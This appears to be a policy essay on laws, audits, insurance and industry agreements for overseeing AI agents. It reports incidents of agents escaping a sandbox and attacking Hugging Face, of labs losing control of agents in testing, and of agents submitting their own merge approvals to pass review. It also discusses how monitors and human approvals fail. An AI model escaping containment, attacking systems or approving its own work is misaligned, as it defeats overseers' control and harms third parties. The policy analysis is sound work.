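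The EU AI Act probably does not class most coding agents as high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents by what they do. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, while a coding agent built on the same model normally has only transparency duties under the Act, such as telling people they are dealing with AI. A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, may apply if the agent's code goes into a product sold with software. A company could therefore let its coding agent run on auto-approve and merge the results unread without breaching Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

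Agents that run computer systems are harder to classify. Nannini and colleagues class them as high-risk if they operate critical infrastructure, but that depends on the definition of a safety component, which the 2026 amendments narrowed. A system intended only for automation or efficiency no longer counts as having a safety function. The definition still includes components whose failure would endanger people or property, so an agent whose failure could cut off a city's electricity might be covered even if its maker sells it as a convenience.

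Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human approver does not take a system out of the EU AI Act's high-risk class, because human involvement "has no effect on the classification" (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026). A general-purpose tool can also count as high-risk if its maker doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*).

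Frontier laboratories have further duties as makers of general-purpose models. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must evaluate it, test it against attacks, secure it and report serious incidents. These duties apply to the model and don't cover how closely a customer supervises an agent built on it.

### Older rules for trading and payments

US share trading offers a precedent for a minimum standard that stopped firms from competing by skipping checks. Some brokers used to let clients send orders straight to an exchange unchecked, because each check added a tiny delay and these clients competed on speed. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, banned the practice for all brokers at once. Brokers must have automated controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or appears to be a mistake. They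 must review these controls regularly, and their chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

Knight Capital's failure in 2012 led to the SEC's first enforcement of the rule. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that received the unwanted trades, but had not connected it to anything that could stop further orders. The SEC also found fault with the chief executive's annual certification. The case shows that a required check can fail even when a company has certified its controls. Knight's $12 million penalty was under 3 percent of what it had already lost on the trades, so the fine added little to its incentive to be careful. Inspectors testing the controls beforehand could have done more than the fine did.

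Payment-card companies require merchants by contract to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. Under the standard, if a company manually reviews the payment software it develops, someone other than the author must do the review, and management must approve the change before release. The standard also accepts automated review.

A rule that someone other than the author must review code is less clear when an agent writes the code. If the agent counts as the author, the developer who gave it the task can be the only reviewer. If that developer counts as the author, a second person must review the change. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, independent review was far less common when the developer was counted as the author. A rule-maker could settle the question by treating whoever runs an agent as the author of its code.

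### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companies that develop frontier models and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* adds that they must review the framework every year and publish a report on each new model before the model's release.

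California's *SB 53* also covers agents that a laboratory uses only internally. It provides for companies to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law protects staff who report serious dangers, and a large developer that breaks it faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

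SB 53 sets no minimum level of oversight. Each company writes its own framework and must follow it, but can weaken it if it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic reduced its commitments in February 2026. The law could also encourage companies to make vague commitments, which are harder to break.

The attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents exposed another gap. California's AI law requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, but according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI did not have to report this one. Under the law, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic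 risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks and follow them, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. An amendment now defines those developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The final version, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Those rules could make the law more demanding over time.

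Both laws could be short-lived. An executive order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A draft Senate bill would override state AI laws, but it would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Such a law could set a stronger minimum standard than the state laws it replaced, depending on what the duty required.

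### Liability for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and caused their harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. The maker cannot avoid liability through its terms of use.

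Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work. An agent's maker may have to pay if the agent deletes a family's photographs, but the directive gives a company no claim if the agent deletes its customer database. Nor does the directive cover the leak of card details from the shop, though customers may be able to claim under data protection law. When a coding agent harms the business using it, the contract usually determines who pays, and software sellers commonly use the contract to limit their liability.

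Courts will also have to decide what makes an agent defective. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. An injured person might argue that an agent able to delete files without any check fails this test, and the maker might reply that the user turned the check off.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The suit relies on two laws that are much broader than SB 53. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares.

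Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and of misleading the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*).

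OpenAI told Boone that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. It also said that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. If the problem is that widespread, a rule for every laboratory would be fairer than a suit against one. But similar failures at rival laboratories would not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

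The state wants court orders that change OpenAI's practices, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If 80 incidents counted as one violation each, the two defendants' penalties would total only $400,000, though a court could count violations differently. Surrendering profits would remove the gain from skipping a check, but a court would first have to work out which profits came from skipping it.

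The outcome of the nuisance claim is uncertain. California cities and counties used the same theory to obtain a $305 million settlement from lead paint makers in 2019, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim over opioids in 2021. Even if California loses, the suit may encourage laboratories to disclose more, because one of its main allegations is that OpenAI's public statements did not match what it knew.

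### What insurers exclude and require

Insurance can turn a rare future loss into a yearly cost. If insurers charged more for weak oversight, a company that dropped a useful check would pay for part of the expected harm in its next premium. This would correct one of the conditions for a harmful race, which is that companies gain immediately from skipping a check while the harm comes later.

Some insurers have chosen to exclude AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that let general liability insurers exclude claims arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large US insurer, drafted a broader exclusion, applying to any actual or alleged use of AI, for policies that cover executives and professional mistakes. An exclusion leaves the insured company to bear the loss, which gives it a stronger reason to be careful, but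 its victims may get nothing if it can't pay.

Others sell specialised cover. In 2025, Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London introduced a policy that covers legal claims when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. A chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95 to 85 percent could qualify, while one that makes the expected number of mistakes might not. This condition does not depend on whether anyone supervises the system. Insurers also have too few past claims to estimate how much a human reviewer or a sandbox reduces losses, so they cannot yet set accurate discounts for either.

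A dispute over cyber insurance shows how an insurer's condition about oversight might work. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a customer's policy after a ransomware attack. The customer had said that it required a second proof of identity for certain logins, but Travelers found that it used this protection only on its firewall, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. An insurer could likewise require human approval for every change to a live system and check the records after a loss. Bashi AI's records would have contained a valid approval for all 263 merges, although agents had submitted 71 of those approvals. To be useful, a condition would have to require evidence that reviewers catch faults, such as results from tests with planted faults.

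### Inattention, unpayable losses and foreign rivals

Each measure has to work even when people give approvals without paying attention, a company cannot pay for the harm it causes, or competitors are outside the law's reach.

| Measure | Approval without attention | Harm too large to pay for | Firms outside the jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Weak: requires awareness of automation bias, not a detection rate | Useful: duties apply before harm | Covers foreign firms that place AI on the EU market |
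| Market access rule | Strong if the automated limits are connected | Strong: blocks orders above a limit | Covers foreign clients who trade through US brokers |
| Card standard | Weak: requires a second person, not a careful one | Some help: review comes before release | Applies wherever card contracts require it |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Depends on the company's own framework | Some help: requires risk assessments | May not reach laboratories with no business in either state |
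| Product Liability Directive | Strong: a signature does not excuse a defect | Weak beyond the company's assets | An EU importer can be liable for a foreign maker |
| California's suit | Depends on what a court orders | Orders could help, but penalties can't exceed what the company can pay | Binds only OpenAI |
| Insurance | Weak if insurers rely on records | Pays only up to the policy limit | Usually voluntary for foreign and domestic firms alike |

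Liability is the best legal tool against careless approval because it depends on the result rather than the paperwork. The AI Act's approach is harder to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause people to over-rely on a system. A provider can warn a deployer's staff about automation bias, but it can't reduce the number of decisions their manager expects them to make in an hour.

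Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harm that exceeds what it can pay. Suppose a company with $20 million in assets runs agents that have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. A check that costs $10,000 a year and halves that chance would prevent $50,000 of expected harm a year. But the company can lose only its $20 million, so the check is worth just $1,000 a year to it. If the law required $100 million of insurance and premiums fully reflected the risk, the check would be worth $6,000 a year to the company, still less than its price. For harm on that scale, the law has to require the check in advance.

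Foreign competition makes strict oversight rules harder to maintain for AI research than for AI products. The AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, so a foreign seller gains no advantage there from weaker rules at home. But a laboratory abroad could use poorly supervised agents to speed up its research and sell nothing in Europe until later. Governments that fear this may hesitate to set strict minimum oversight requirements for their own laboratories. In early 2026, most risk management by AI companies was still voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

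### The case against mandatory human approval

A law that required a person to approve every risky action could make companies less safe. In an Anthropic experiment, an automated reviewer caught 89 percent of dangerous commands. If only human approval satisfied the law, a company might drop such a reviewer and rely on people who catch far fewer.

Requiring both checks would avoid that loss, but could take a lot of reviewers' time for little benefit. The testers would have raised the combined detection rate by only 0.6 percentage points. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each approval takes 16.3 seconds, the median for ordinary prompts in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people would spend about 800 hours on approvals for each additional dangerous command they stopped. Reviewers who caught 60 percent of what the automated reviewer missed, roughly the rate at which Yan's participants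 blocked overreach, would reduce that to about 70 hours.

In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying once somebody is checking. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours the researcher Ben Green's proposal that institutions be required to justify their use of an AI system and submit it to democratic review, instead of relying on an individual to catch its mistakes.

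There are still good reasons to involve people. The automated reviewer's seller designed its main test, and an attack that fools the reviewer could work against every customer. Manual approval also limits how much an agent can do before somebody notices a problem. A person who approves a change can be questioned about it later, though a company can also name someone responsible for an automated check.

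A law could require a result and leave the method open. For example, any check on an agent's access to a live database might have to catch 90 percent of planted dangerous commands while blocking no more than 1 percent of harmless ones. Someone outside the company would have to choose the commands and keep them secret, or companies would tune their reviewers to the test. The market access rule already relies on automated limits, since no person could have examined Knight's 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The law could still require human approval for the few actions that nobody can undo, where even 15 minutes of careful reading would add little to a company's costs.

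## Outside auditors and agreements among competitors

Competitors may not need a law to make them keep a check that slows their work, if each would keep it as long as the others did. Suppose two laboratories are deciding whether to keep monitoring their own agents. If both monitor, each expects a payoff of 100. If both stop, they work faster but share a greater danger, and each expects 80. If only one stops, it expects 95 and the other expects 70.

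If its rival monitors, a laboratory gets 100 by monitoring and 95 by stopping. If the rival has stopped, the laboratory gets 70 by monitoring and 80 by stopping. With these numbers, monitoring is the better choice only if the laboratory is more than two-thirds sure that its rival monitors. If it is 50 percent sure, it expects 85 from monitoring and 87.5 from stopping. If it is 90 percent sure, it expects 97 from monitoring and 93.5 from stopping.

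Laboratories can see one another's releases, but not how closely a rival monitors its internal agents. The rival's assurance is weak evidence, because a laboratory that had stopped monitoring would want others to believe it hadn't. An outside auditor could help if it is strict. If the auditor clears every laboratory that monitors but also half of those that have stopped, a clean report would raise a laboratory's confidence that its rival is monitoring from 50 percent to only 67 percent, the break-even point.

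Verification alone fails if a laboratory gains enough by stopping its monitoring. If the laboratory that stopped alone expected 105 instead of 95, it would stop even if it were certain that its rival monitored. An agreement would then need a penalty, or rivals that could respond quickly. Fudenberg and Koh show that a quick response is harder when progress is hidden. The auditor also has to test checks with planted faults, because confirming that a check exists does not expose careless approvals or a weak automated reviewer.

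### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits.

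1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **Internal verification.** A team inside the company makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **External audit.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
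4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no legal force. It says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

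The accord applies to training as well as released products, so it covers the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But it sets no minimum for internal controls, so a company that monitored a tenth of its agents' work could say that it had them. Gan points out that the accord also doesn't require companies to publish what their auditors find. An unpublished audit may improve a company's own controls, but it can't reassure a rival that is deciding whether to keep a similar check.

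### The accord in a model of the race

Gan also applies his model of three racing laboratories to the accord. Each laboratory divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. Slowing down gives safety research more time, which usually reduces the cumulative hazard, meaning the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

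N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, κ is how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three laboratories, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month. If one rule set the same research share for all three, the hurdle would be 0.25 percent a month, because going faster together would not change anyone's odds of winning. The accord changes none of these four quantities, so in the model the laboratories race as fast as before.

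Audits could still reduce the risk by making laboratories put more effort into safety. If every laboratory raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. This assumes the laboratories would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing, and the chance would fall further if they did not. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1 percent.

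One laboratory slowing down alone would achieve much less than a common rule. If it slowed to the pace the rule would set, its rivals would cut the share of their computing used for capability research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57 percent.

These results depend on the scenario Gan fitted the model to. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, still nearly seven times the common rule's. The model also assumes that each laboratory's research share stays constant, and it leaves out revenue from customers.

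For oversight of agents, the more important limitation is that the model does not include monitoring or auditing. It supports the fairly obvious point that companies can promise to keep their controls without promising anything about speed. It cannot show whether audits would lead companies to keep their checks, because Gan sets the level of safety effort by hand. If audits raised that effort as much as in his example, the reduction of 21 percentage points would be well worth having.

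### Assessors inside the laboratories

In September 2026, shortly before the accord, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to check whether it followed its safety practices. He compared the evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff, and called the step key to verifying any commitment to slow down. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised the same. In this case, a rival's announcement seems to have pushed OpenAI toward more scrutiny.

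Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun receiving this access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require some redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

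A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of them.

| Arrangement | Access | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, employee-like | Risk assessments | METR publishes; Anthropic can require some redactions |
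| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within set rules | Whether models try to subvert oversight in training, tests and internal use | Apollo publishes and can explain its limits; OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | On site for six weeks | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception | Transluce publishes; OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |

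Critics told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that OpenAI's program falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage the staff most likely to know about a skipped check from coming forward. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

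Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised, but he welcomes the pilots because nobody forced the company to allow them. OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling the accord, which required only an independent auditor or evaluator.

#### What the assessors can publish

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep rivals from learning anything confidential that would speed up their own work. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

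This is a reasonable use of an auditor, who can see a company's secrets and give its rivals only a conclusion. But the rivals must trust the auditor's judgment, and METR and Anthropic's researchers were quite uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. A yes-or-no finding, such as whether monitoring covered every internal run, would remain more useful after redaction than an estimate of how fast research is accelerating.

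METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is some evidence against the harshest criticism of METR, which Gyges makes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, some of which METR has disclosed. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, which no bank can do to its regulator. METR's candour so far doesn't rebut that point, because a company is most likely to end the arrangement when the findings are worst.

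#### Who pays

An auditor that depends on a company's fees may hesitate to criticise it. Anthropic says that its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR is better placed than most because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. By contrast, Anthropic paid for Apollo's test of auto mode. The accord requires the auditor to be independent but does not stop the company from choosing and paying it. Paying auditors from a common fund and having a third party assign them would weaken the link between a favourable report and the next contract.

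#### Everyday oversight of internal agents

Apollo's pilot comes closest to examining everyday oversight. Its team will look for models' attempts to subvert controls during internal use and check whether a monitor could detect the relevant reasoning. OpenAI also lists monitoring systems as a subject of its program. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need to examine a company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover all deployments, because tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack.

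But a monitor that can detect bad behaviour is of little use if nobody has switched it on or staff dismiss its alerts. An assessment of everyday oversight would measure how much of the agents' work is monitored, how much of their code is merged without anyone reading it, how often staff override an alert and how many planted faults reviewers catch. It would repeat these measurements after a rival's release. None of the published plans described above includes such a set of measurements, although METR's access at Anthropic may be broad enough to collect them.

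### The antitrust problem

US antitrust law forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If laboratories agreed to delay new models, customers could argue that the agreement restricted supply. An agreement to monitor internal agents is easier to defend, because it sets a safety standard and leaves each company free to compete on price and quality. Gan notes that the Justice Department's guidance calls for weighing the benefits of qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting against their harms. Monitoring still uses computing that could have served customers, so an agreement to monitor could also reduce supply.

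Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). They allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The suit shows that safety talks can expose companies to lawsuits, though filing a suit does not prove that the talks are illegal.

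*AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), published by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could give the largest laboratories cover to agree on prices or keep out smaller competitors. Guidance could list what laboratories may discuss, such as monitoring methods and incidents, and what they may not, such as prices and customers. Private plaintiffs could still sue, though a court might give the guidance some weight. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a legal paper, includes proposals for both exemptions and guidance.

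Public audits could reduce the need for talks between competitors. Anthropic has promised to match careful rivals in some circumstances. If auditors published which checks each laboratory kept, Anthropic could act on that promise without negotiating. Companies are generally free to respond independently to public information.

### Sharing incidents

Laboratories could also share reports of what went wrong. If a certain kind of agent failure happens about once every five years at each of six laboratories, sharing reports would cut a laboratory's average wait to learn of one from five years to ten months. The accord provides for meetings on standards but does not require companies to tell one another about incidents. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

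Airlines learned the value of sharing safety warnings from a crash. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

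The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a national system for reporting such mistakes, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA has no power to punish anyone and removes names from the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. In the late 1990s, airlines, manufacturers, unions and the government also formed a team that studies safety data and agrees on remedies. By the FAA's account, the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. The FAA credits the team's work along with new aircraft, new regulations and other measures, so the part of the decline due to exchanging reports is unknown and could be much smaller than the total.

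AI laboratories have more reason to keep quiet about incidents. A report might reveal an unreleased model's abilities or give an attacker a working method, and California is already using OpenAI's undisclosed incidents against it in court. A system like NASA's would need a neutral body to receive the reports and some protection for companies that file them promptly. That protection should not cover liability for the harm itself, or companies could escape it by sharing the incident.

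### Companies and developers outside the arrangements

The accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, so a shop or a bank that only uses agents has made no promise about how it supervises them. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and Amazon, which sells Kiro, also did not sign. Embedding assessors in every company that uses agents would be impractical, since placing six in each of 10,000 companies would take 60,000 assessors.

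Ordinary audits such as SOC 2 cover more companies, but Bashi AI's approvals show how an agent can produce the evidence an auditor expects. Tool makers could help by publishing how often customers in each industry bypass prompts or merge changes without review. A company that thought its rivals reviewed nothing might learn that most of them still review changes. But if the figures showed that review was rare, careful companies might decide they were doing more than they had to.

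All six signatories are American (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Suppose a laboratory in the earlier example has a domestic rival and a foreign one, and either could do it the same harm by dropping its monitoring. If the laboratory is 90 percent sure that the domestic rival will monitor but only 50 percent sure that the foreign one will, and the two decide independently, the chance that both monitor is 45 percent. That is below the two-thirds the laboratory needs, so it would stop monitoring even though the domestic audit had worked. Raising its confidence in the foreign rival to 75 percent would be just enough to change the decision, but that would require inspectors whom both governments would admit.
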